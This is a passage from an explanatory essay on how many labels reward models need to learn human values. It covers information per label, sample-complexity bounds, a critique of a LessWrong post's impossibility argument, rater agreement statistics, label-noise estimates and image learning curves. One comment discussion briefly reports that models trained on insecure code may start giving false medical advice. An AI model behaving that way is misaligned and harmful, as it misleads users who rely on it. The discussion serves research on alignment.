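The exponent can depend on how quickly situations become rare, as well as on margins. Novikov's model of situations met at random shows this without any noise. If the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the error falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 1, the exponent is 1/2. With a = 0.25, which gives a much longer tail of rare cases, the exponent is 0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times the data. If moral questions have a longer tail of odd cases than photographs of animals do, this could slow learning far more than disagreement between raters does. The effect should be smaller in real networks because they generalise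 between cases.

### How much one label can carry

Counting labels treats them as equal, but they differ in how much information they can hold. A correct label from a set of a thousand equally common classes carries log2(1,000), or almost 10 bits. A comparison has two possible outcomes and carries at most 1 bit. Noise reduces this further, to

1 + η·log2(η) + (1 − η)·log2(1 − η)

bits. At η = 0.16, the flip rate that corresponds to 73% agreement, about 0.37 bits remain. One clean thousand-class label can therefore hold as much information as 27 such comparisons. If a study found that a reward model needed 20 times as many labels as a thousand-class image classifier, the difference in units could account for all of it.

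The correction can also go too far, because a thousand-class learner has far more boundaries to find and so needs more bits in total. Comparing a yes-or-no evaluative question with a yes-or-no perceptual one is fairer, but their labels can still carry different amounts of information. If only 1% of a batch of photographs show dogs, a "dog or not" label carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. A noisy comparison between two answers carries more than four times as much.

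The information needed to identify a rule also sets a lower limit on the number of labels. Identifying one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits, so no method can do it reliably with fewer than about 20 perfect yes-or-no labels, or about 55 comparisons with 16% noise. Unlike these *necessary* numbers, the 337 examples in the customs official's case are a *sufficient* number, which guarantees success although fewer examples may be enough. A large sufficient number may therefore only mean that the problem is hard to analyse.

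### How many features a judgement draws on

Theorists usually assume that a frozen pretrained model turns each answer into d numbers, called features, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the d weights from comparisons, rather than choosing a reward model from a numbered list of rules.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for the standard Bradley-Terry method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the typical error in the estimated score gap between two answers is at most

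C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (c²n)), where c = 1/(2 + e^S + e^(−S)).

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant and S is a limit on how large the scores can be. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error. The bound is on the average error over pairs like those in the data, so it does not guarantee that the answer with the highest learned score is good.

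The factor c makes the guarantee much weaker when scores can be large. The term 1/c² is about 26 when S is 1, 490 when S is 3 and 22,600 when S is 5. Nearly everybody chooses the better answer whether the gap in scores is large or enormous, so wide gaps make it easier to learn which answer is better but harder to learn how much better it is.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that in general no method can make the squared error shrink faster than d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. But people often decide on the basis of a few features, as when a buyer chooses a phone by its price and camera and ignores where it was made. If only k of the d features matter, the best achievable rate improves to k·ln(d/k)/n. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, the rate is about 60/n rather than 4,096/n,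 so reaching the same error would take nearly 70 times fewer comparisons if the constants are similar.

The method that achieves this rate has to try every possible set of k features, which is impractical for large d. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, and Yao and colleagues prove that it comes close to the best rate under certain conditions on the data. They also report that methods of this kind beat standard ones on real comparisons of chatbot answers.

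These results are not specific to values. Yao and colleagues point out that their rates are of the same order as those for recovering a sparse signal from ordinary numerical measurements, even though a comparison supplies at most one bit. Using comparisons instead of measurements adds only a constant factor. A linear probe for "dog" and a linear reward on the same pretrained model also have the same d. The reward would need many more labels only if it drew on many more of the features, or if its labels were noisier.

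Training comparisons also need to be about the right things. Pukdee and colleagues call this property connectivity, and it is high when the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. They trained a linear reward on frozen features from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested all four versions on one general-purpose set, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had fairly wide margins but low connectivity to the test, and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A dataset with narrower margins and much higher connectivity reached 78%. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%, eight points above the lowest result from the same number of comparisons. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the test labels came from another reward model, not from people.

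Comparisons can also produce an error floor that isn't caused by noise. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues altered artificial preferences so that no set of scores could reproduce them. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for preferences that fit the model. If human preferences contain many such cycles, more comparisons will not remove that part of the error.

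### A calculation that arrives at 20 billion

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar bound to argue that machines could not realistically learn human values if those values had many independent dimensions. It supposes that values are learnable because evolution restricted human motivation to a few channels. The calculation concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their actions.

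The formula comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An expert acts in a world whose states have k known features, each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might record a collision and another which lane the car is in. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner never sees the weights. It watches m demonstrations, averages how much of each feature the expert accumulates, and looks for a way of acting that accumulates about the same. Abbeel and Ng prove that

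m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations suffice to come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, with an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For the post's settings, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations.

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
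| 0.9 (about 10 steps) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 (about 100 steps) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of samples needed by 177, which the post rounds to about 200. It concludes that "we are doomed" if complex values need at least 20 billion samples.

But the theorem shows only that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, not that a thousand, or ten, would be too few. The post calls this the number of "necessary" demonstrations, although its footnote quotes the original wording, "it suffices".

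The bound is also loose in its dependence on the number of features, k, which is the part that matters to the argument. The factor k arises because the proof requires each feature average to be accurate to within a margin proportional to 1/√k, so that the errors stay small when combined as a straight-line distance. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of that margin, and so in proportion to k. This requirement is unnecessary because the weights add up to at most 1. If every feature average is within some margin of its true value, the total reward is within the same margin, however many features there are.

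*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives a bound for essentially the same problem, with the number of features appearing only inside the logarithm. Under this bound, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 1.8 rather than 177. Syed and Schapire believe the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, citing a conversation with Abbeel. The increase is small largely because the total weight is fixed, so each of a thousand features must on average matter less than each of ten.

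The post's tolerance is also much stricter than it looks. It describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but when γ is 0.99, rewards of up to 1 per step can add up to 100, so 0.1 is a thousandth of the largest possible total. Allowing an error of 10% of that total, or 10, would reduce the figure for 1,000 features from 21 billion to 2.1 million under Abbeel and Ng's formula, and to about 19,000 under Syed and Schapire's. An expert may earn much less than the maximum, so a sensible tolerance could lie between 0.1 and 10.

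Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than their formula requires. In one, an expert moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With the post's tolerances, the formula gives a figure of about a billion demonstrations, but a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. The program imitated all five, as far as the researchers could tell by watching. Both worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose the features for the learner, whereas in real life choosing the features is a large part of the problem.

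Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that recovering a suitable reward function can require on the order of n·log n samples, where n is the number of states in the environment. Some of these problems therefore do become harder as they grow, but the bound depends on the number of states rather than dimensions of value, so it does not repair the post's argument. The lower bound of Yao and colleagues comes closer to supporting that argument. For comparisons, a reward that draws on 1,000 features does take about 100 times as many labels as one that draws on 10.

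The post opens by saying that its numbers are less certain than their direction. For comparisons, the direction holds up, but the claim of impossibility does not. The post also proposes testing how many comparisons it takes before a person's further choices become predictable. It predicts that the gains will level off after about 150 comparisons if values have 10 dimensions, and that this number will grow at a rate between k·log k and k², where k is the number of dimensions. By the same rule, 1,000 dimensions would require between 45,000 and 1.5 million comparisons.

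### One direction for "goodness" and one for "elephant"

A commenter on the post offers different evidence that values are simple. A language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice. Often a single direction or a handful of directions in the model's activations control this change. The commenter infers that the model's grasp of morality occupies a very small space.

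Another reader replies that a model probably also has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant", and that this does not mean anyone could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction works because the rest of the model contains information about elephants, and a direction for goodness likewise depends on everything the model has learned about good and bad. The number of directions is therefore little evidence of how many examples a mind would need to learn either concept from nothing.

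The first commenter largely accepts this, and suggests that the concept lies in how the weights link the goodness direction to everything else. An entire model can fit into 8 gigabytes, so the concept must be smaller than that, but 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, which is far too generous a limit to be useful. Another comment disputes the idea of an evolutionary bottleneck. What a person comes to value also depends on a lifetime of experience, so their values can be complex even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple.

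The elephant reply is right about learning from scratch, but developers who add labels to a pretrained model need only enough labels to find a direction the model already has. The number of directions is then a relevant measure of how much is left to learn. By that measure, "goodness" could take about as few labels as "elephant", provided that the model's existing direction matches the judgements of the people who supply the labels.

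## How much raters disagree about facts and about values

In learning theory, the number of labels a learner needs depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the errors are random. Researchers can partly measure both by having several people label the same items. The published figures are hard to compare because they use different statistics, and the same set of labels can score 33% on one and 80% on another.

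### Five raters and six comparisons

Suppose five raters each read six pairs of chatbot answers and say whether answer A or answer B is better.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Pairs of raters who agree (of 10) | Raters who match the other four (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | B | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | 6 | 4 |
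| 4 | B | B | B | A | B | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | A | B | A | A | B | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | B | A | B | A | B | 4 | 1.5 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same label. Here, 40 of the 60 pairs agree (67%). All five raters agree on only two of the six comparisons, so unanimous agreement is 33%.

Some agreement would occur even if nobody read the answers. These raters used A and B equally often, so two people guessing would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

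κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for the table is (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.33. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by guessing, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two moderators each mark a random 5% of posts as harmful, they agree on 90.5% of posts but have a kappa of 0.

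Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the thirty without replacement differ. This is 2 × 15 × 15 / (30 × 29), or 0.517, which gives an α of 0.36. Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss's kappa (used above) for a larger group who all see every item, and alpha when some raters skip some items.

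The rater ceiling is how often one rater's label matches the majority of the other four, counting a tie as half a match. In comparison 5, each of the three raters who chose A faces a tie among the others, and each of the two who chose B is outvoted three to one, so the comparison contributes 1.5 matches out of 5. The total is 21 matches out of 30, a ceiling of 70%. Counting each rater's own vote towards the majority would raise the figure to 80%, but this would overstate how well a rater agrees with the others. The ceiling describes a typical person, and a model can exceed it. A model that always predicted the majority of all five raters would score 100% against that majority.

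### What people see in small photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, paid 2,571 people to sort its 10,000 test images and collected about 51 labels for each. They chose small, blurry images because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different things that a small number of labels would have shown hardly any disagreement.

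Even so, only about 5% of the labels in this dataset, CIFAR-10H, are wrong, according to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021). The errors cluster on a minority of hard images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each image by how uncertain people's labels were, and more than 80% score below 0.1.

The error rate depends heavily on how workers are paid and checked. Peterson and colleagues showed each worker an obvious image every twenty trials and dropped the 14 people who got more than a quarter of these wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* describes a second dataset, CIFAR-10N, which uses the same ten classes. Its makers rewarded people who labelled a lot, rejected only spam, such as giving every image the same label, and kept workers whose accuracy was below 60%. About 18% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, where workers chose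 among a hundred classes, 40% are wrong.

Official test labels are usually more accurate than a single worker's label, but they contain errors too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then showed each flagged item to five people. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it. By this test, at least 0.5% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong, as are at least 5.8% of those in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in a thousand classes. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the items the program didn't flag.

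Some of the ImageNet errors have no agreed correction, so even for perceptual categories, there is not always a single right label. Of the 2,916 errors that the checkers confirmed, a majority preferred the program's suggested label in 1,428 cases. In another 597, most said that both labels fitted, as when a photograph shows two objects. Most checkers accepted neither label in 293 cases, and no option won a majority in the remaining 598.

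Northcutt and colleagues also checked IMDB film reviews, which are labelled by whether the reviewer's star rating was high or low. At least 2.9% of these labels are wrong, about half the ImageNet rate. But a rater can judge whether a reviewer liked a film without having any opinion of the film, so the low error rate is weak evidence about how well people agree in their own evaluations.

### Which answer is better

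The best-known figures on how often raters agree when comparing chatbot answers date from 2022. OpenAI reported that the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a second group, whose labels it did not use for training, agreed about 77%. Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the crowdworkers who compared answers for its helpful-and-harmless dataset, HH-RLHF.

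The table compares these figures with those for images. The last column converts them to a rough kappa where possible. The kappas for the CIFAR datasets are calculated by assuming that the classes are about equally common and that two raters agree as often as the square of the average accuracy, which is the minimum possible. For CIFAR-10H, this gives 90% agreement, compared with 10% by chance.

| Labels | Question | Statistic | Value | Approximate kappa |
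|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Which of 10 classes? | Share of single labels that are wrong | 5% | At least 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10N | Which of 10 classes? | Share of single labels that are wrong | 18% | At least 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100N | Which of 100 classes? | Share of single labels that are wrong | 40% | At least 0.35 |
| ImageNet | Is the official label right? | Label accepted by fewer than 3 of 5 checkers | At least 5.8% | – |
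| IMDB reviews | Is the review positive? | Label accepted by fewer than 3 of 5 checkers | At least 2.9% | – |
| InstructGPT | Which answer is better? | Raw agreement between raters | 73% | 0.46 |
| HH-RLHF | Which answer is better? | Raw agreement between researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Is the answer correct? | Unanimous agreement of three raters | 75% | At most 0.67 |

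When someone checks the raters' work, people agree less about which answer is better than about what a small photograph shows. Agreement is much higher in CIFAR-10H, where people labelled photographs, than in InstructGPT, where they compared answers. But after correcting for chance, people who carelessly label a hundred kinds of object may agree no more than people who carefully compare answers.

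Low agreement also limits how well anyone can predict a single rater's choice. The rater ceiling is the highest accuracy a model can reach at predicting a randomly chosen rater's choice when it sees only the question and the two answers. With two options and many raters, this ceiling lies between the raw agreement A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. It is at the lower end if raters are unanimous on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest, and at the upper end if they split in the same proportion on every comparison. The range is 73% to 84% for A = 73%, and 63% to 76% for A = 63%. With A = 63%, a reward model tested on single labels like those in HH-RLHF would therefore have an error floor of roughly 24% to 37%. By comparison, the official CIFAR-10 label predicts a random CIFAR-10H label 95% of the time.

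More recent datasets ask several people about each comparison, which makes their disagreements visible. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that many comparisons in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have split votes. The usual practice of keeping only the majority label hides these splits. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which even experienced Reddit moderators often disagreed about the same content.

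### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Raters may disagree because one of them clicked the wrong button, or because they want different things from an answer. Kraus and Kroll call the unwanted variation noise and the meaningful variation signal, and expect the mix to depend on the task. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer. Guidelines can define most image classes well, though some pictures are ambiguous. Raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience to identify sexist or political language, and Kraus and Kroll argue that such items have no single correct label.

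One way to separate the two is to ask the same people again later. Suppose that raters repeat their own earlier choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 63% of the time. If slips are random, a slip rate of about 5% explains the inconsistency within each person, and on its own would leave two raters agreeing 90% of the time. The other 27 points of disagreement would come from stable differences between people. (Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so the second round has to come well after the first.)

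Another way is to improve the instructions and see how much disagreement disappears. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) did this while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for models that judge answers to questions about images. Three expert raters said whether each answer was correct and which of two answers was better. In pilot rounds, some raters marked answers down over trivial or undecidable points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. After the researchers revised the instructions to focus on major errors and major omissions, unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

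When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so those rates correspond to raw agreement of 74% before the change and 83% after it. If all the disagreement were random, clarifying the question would have reduced the flip rate from about 15% to 9%, and with it the number of extra labels needed to overcome the noise.

When raters judged which answer was better, the rate of "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. This doesn't mean that they found quality as easy to judge as correctness. They could answer "better", "worse" or "about the same", and if non-disagreement means that no two raters preferred opposite answers, random choices would reach 56%. Random yes-or-no answers would be unanimous only 25% of the time.

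A definition can also raise agreement by changing the concept being rated. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using definitions designed to make raters agree. The raters did agree, and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that, so a model that learned those labels perfectly would not have learned what viewers mean by "violent". The instructions in *Multimodal RewardBench* seem much more sensible, but they also partly replaced the question of whether an answer is correct with the narrower question of whether it contains a major error.

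If disagreement depends on who the rater is, it is hard to attribute to carelessness. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2021 study, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked Americans to rate how toxic various posts were and to answer questions about their own beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Fang and colleagues cite several later studies in which people from different backgrounds preferred different chatbot answers.

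Extra labels help correct accidental errors. If raters mislabel 16% of examples by accident, the majority of nine raters is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But when raters split 60 to 40 between preferring brief and thorough answers, collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of the split. Someone has to decide whose preferences the system should follow before anyone can call the majority label right or wrong.

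A developer can postpone this decision by training on the share of votes each label received instead of the majority label. Peterson and colleagues did so for images, and accuracy rose for all eight types of network and on every test set. The average gain was one percentage point on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and two on a set of less typical ones. The votes help because people's mistakes are informative. An image that some people call a cat and others call a dog probably looks like both.

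Training on vote shares instead of majority labels helps less consistently when the data are comparisons. Fang and colleagues trained standard reward models on each and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known preferences. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref data scored 75.9% with majority labels and 71.7% with vote shares. With HelpSteer3, vote shares did better, at 79.4% against 77.7%. These datasets have a handful of votes per comparison, far fewer than the 51 per image in CIFAR-10H, so their vote shares are much rougher.

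A standard reward model can represent an even split among raters only by giving the two answers nearly equal scores. It therefore can't distinguish a comparison on which every rater is indifferent from one on which half the raters love the first answer and the other half hate it.

Mistakes that raters share belong to neither group, because they cause no disagreement. Northcutt and colleagues found that the label errors in the datasets they studied were mostly systematic. On mislabelled ImageNet images, larger models reproduced the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and predicted the corrected labels less often. If such images made up six percentage points more of the test set, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

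### Why one dataset has 4% noise and another 48%

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so nobody can compute rater agreement from them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label noise in preference datasets with Cleanlab, software based on the method Northcutt and colleagues used to flag suspicious labels. The estimates are 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

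The method starts with a classifier that predicts each item's label without having trained on that item. The software estimates how often items of each true class receive each wrong label, using the cases where the classifier predicts a different label with high confidence, and adds these estimates up to get an overall error rate. It then flags that share of the items, starting with those whose given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative. Pan and colleagues' noise estimate is the number of flagged items divided by the total, for example 125,334 out of 321,600 for HH-RLHF.

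The software flags labels that are hard to predict, but a flagged label may still be correct. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check the flagged items, they confirmed only 51% as errors on average across the datasets, and 20% for CIFAR-10. The software also treats the chance of an error as depending only on an item's true class, although raters make more errors on close calls.

Differences in how the answers were labeled probably explain much of the variation. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4, so the label describes that answer. HH-RLHF's raters chose between two answers. Its training set has about 161,000 comparisons, half of 321,600, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each comparison into one "good" answer and one "bad" one. A good answer that lost to an excellent one would then be labeled "bad", and a classifier given only the good answer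 would lack the information that explains the label.

This alone could produce a high estimate. Suppose that raters never make a mistake and that each comparison pairs two answers of random quality. An answer better than 70% of the others then wins 70% of the time. Even though no label is wrong, the best possible classifier would mispredict a quarter of them if it was given only one answer at a time. The error rate is the same in Viering and Loog's example of items at positions between 0 and 1.

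The figure for SHP is hard to take literally. If 48% of its labels were random reversals, learning from them would take about 500 times as many examples as learning from clean labels, and no model could predict more than 52% of new labels. Pan and colleagues report only 6.1% for UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, where people and a language model rated how severe the harm in an answer was. These low figures are somewhat suspect too, because a labeller with a consistent bias is easy to predict, so the software would report little noise however wrong the labels were. Still, the PKU-SafeRLHF figure shows that evaluative labels need not be erratic.

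### Adding noise on purpose

In natural data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so some researchers start with reasonably good labels and corrupt a known share of them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues did this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image they added 100 with random labels, and the network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. This worked because the random labels were spread evenly across the digits. Out of every 101 labels for images of a "7", about 11 say "7" and about 10 say each of the other digits, so "7" is still the most common label. The network needed a larger training set to detect this small difference.

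Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar test on comparisons. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose raters say how strongly they prefer one answer to another on a seven-step scale from −3 to 3. In some runs they replaced some labels with random ones, and in others they moved the labels one step up or down to imitate raters who exaggerate or understate their preferences. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%.

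| Share of labels changed | Random replacement | Moved by one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing a label at random reverses the preference three times in seven and turns it into a tie once in seven. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences, on top of any errors already in the data, and lowers the model's score by 8.6 points. Moving a label by one step never reverses a preference and does little damage. Disagreement about how much better an answer is is therefore a minor problem for ranking answers, as long as raters agree on which one is better.

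Afsharrad and colleagues say that the model trained with 25% random labels matches the one trained on clean labels. Both score about 65% on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the model with random labels scores four points lower. That drop may be partly luck, because accuracy on RM-Bench rises by almost four points when the share of random labels goes from 75% to 100%, which more noise should not cause. Every run used the same number of comparisons, so the experiment shows how much noise lowers accuracy at one dataset size, but not how many extra labels would make up for it.

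Better training methods can recover some of the loss without extra labels. Pan and colleagues reversed some of the training labels in HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF and left the test labels unchanged. A model trained the ordinary way then explained 9% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels and 64% in PKU-SafeRLHF's. Their method, which leaves out training labels that clash with those of similar answers, raised these figures to 31% and 77%. The method treats clashing labels as mistakes. The labels they had reversed were mistakes, but in a dataset where 40% of raters sincerely want longer answers, the same method could discard the minority's preferences.

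## Measured learning curves for image classifiers

Claiming that judging takes more labels than recognising requires knowing how many labels recognising takes. Researchers have repeatedly measured how many image classifiers need, and the results vary a great deal, partly because some pictures are much harder to classify than others and partly because researchers measure in different ways.

### From subsets to a curve

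The usual method is to train a network on increasingly large subsets of a dataset and test every version on the same held-out images. For ImageNet, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* started with one photograph per class and went up to 800. At each size the researchers searched again for the best network, because one that works well with a million photographs may work poorly with a thousand. These searches required a lot of computation, and the whole study, which also covered speech and text, took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

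Some methods save computation by retuning less at each training set size. Hoiem and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, once per curve and adjusted only the training schedule at each size. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into separate subsets and trained 16 networks on 25 images per class, eight on 50, and so on up to one on 400. Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022, *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*) trained five networks at each size, using nested subsets, in which each larger set contains all the images in the smaller ones.

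Researchers must also decide whether the fitted curve has a floor, an error level that more examples can't reduce. Hoiem and colleagues include one, while Beck and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the error, which assumes that the floor is zero. Such choices can change the exponent by a factor of two or more. In the 2017 study's translation experiments, fitting a formula with a floor gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two networks of fixed size. Fitting a formula without a floor to the best network at each training set size gave 0.13.

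Fitting a learning curve with an error floor can still produce an impossible value for that floor. For one network that Hoiem and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the best-fitting floor was −2%. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argue that researchers should judge a fitted curve by how well it predicts errors beyond the range used for the fit, rather than by how closely it matches the points used to fit it.

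### Exponents from 0.12 to 0.69

With fewer than about 25 photographs per class, the ImageNet networks of 2017 did little better than random guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time when there are a thousand classes. With more photographs, their error followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.31 when only the top prediction counted and 0.49 when any of the top five could be correct. The exponent of 0.35 that later work often quotes is for cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

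Beck and colleagues found a much steeper curve for nine species of crops and weeds. Between 900 and 9,000 training images, the exponent was 0.62 for error and 0.58 for cross-entropy. They suggest three reasons: plants of one species look more alike than objects such as bicycles do; every plant stood in front of a plain blue background; and a robot supplied the labels from data on which plant it was photographing. Another possible reason is that they drew the training and test images at random from one collection, so different photographs of the same plant could end up in both.

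Giving 5% of the training images a random wrong label lowered the exponent for error from 0.62 to about 0.38. The simple theory of random label flips doesn't predict this drop, since in that theory noise multiplies the number of labels needed without changing the exponent. Noisy scoring can't explain it either, because the test labels were clean. The network may have memorised some of the wrong labels, which would keep its error from falling below a certain level and so lower the exponent estimated from a straight-line fit. Comparisons of chatbot answers contain far more than 5% noise, so a low exponent for a reward model would not by itself show that values are complicated.

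D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, measured three types of network, all trained from scratch, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the exponents for error.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| ResNet | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

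Every type of network has a lower exponent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. But the exponent depends about as much on the network as on the task, and a ResNet has a steeper learning curve on CIFAR-100 than a vision transformer has on CIFAR-10. The 2017 study had concluded that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. The results may conflict partly because the 2017 study chose the network size again for each amount of data, while D'Amico and colleagues did not.

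The order of the tasks changes when training starts from pretrained networks. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on between 5% and 100% of each dataset and fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum error. Their exponent is 0.59 for CIFAR-100 and 0.33 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is unreliable, though, because the same fit implausibly implies that doubling the pretraining data would cut one part of the error more than a thousandfold.

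A learning curve's exponent therefore depends on the task, the network and the fitting method. Comparing the exponent for "good answer" with the exponent for "dog" means little unless the experimenter uses the same network and fitting method for both.

### Turning an exponent into a number of labels

Suppose that multiplying the number of labels by k halves the error above the floor. In the fitted curve, this means that

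A·(kn)^(−α) = ½·A·n^(−α), so k = 2^(1/α).

k does not depend on the starting error or the number of labels already collected. It is 3.2 when α = 0.6 and 7.2 when α = 0.35.

If a classifier trained on 9,000 labelled images has an error rate of 15%, with a floor of 5%, halving the 10 points above the floor would lower its error to 10%. This would take about 28,600 images in total at an exponent of 0.6 and 65,200 at 0.35. Halving the excess again, to reach 7.5%, would take about 91,000 images at 0.6 and 473,000 at 0.35. The lower exponent requires 2.3 times as many images to reach 10% error and 5.2 times as many to reach 7.5%, so it matters more when the developer wants higher accuracy.

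| Exponent | Example | Labels to halve the excess error | Labels to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | ResNet on MNIST | 2.7 times as many | 28 times |
| 0.6 | Roughly, plants on a blue background | 3.2 times | 46 times |
| 0.35 | ImageNet in 2017, cross-entropy | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 0.31 | ImageNet in 2017, first guess | 9.4 times | 1,700 times |
| 0.12 | Vision transformer on CIFAR-100 | 320 times | 215 million times |

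In the case shown in the last row, a developer would change the network or start from a pretrained one rather than collect 215 million times as many labels.

### How pretraining changed the count

In experiments by Hoiem and colleagues, pretraining greatly reduced the number of labeled images a classifier needed. A small ResNet trained from scratch on 400 CIFAR-100 images per class had an error rate of 28%. According to their fitted curve, the same network pretrained on ImageNet would have reached that error rate with about 85 images per class.

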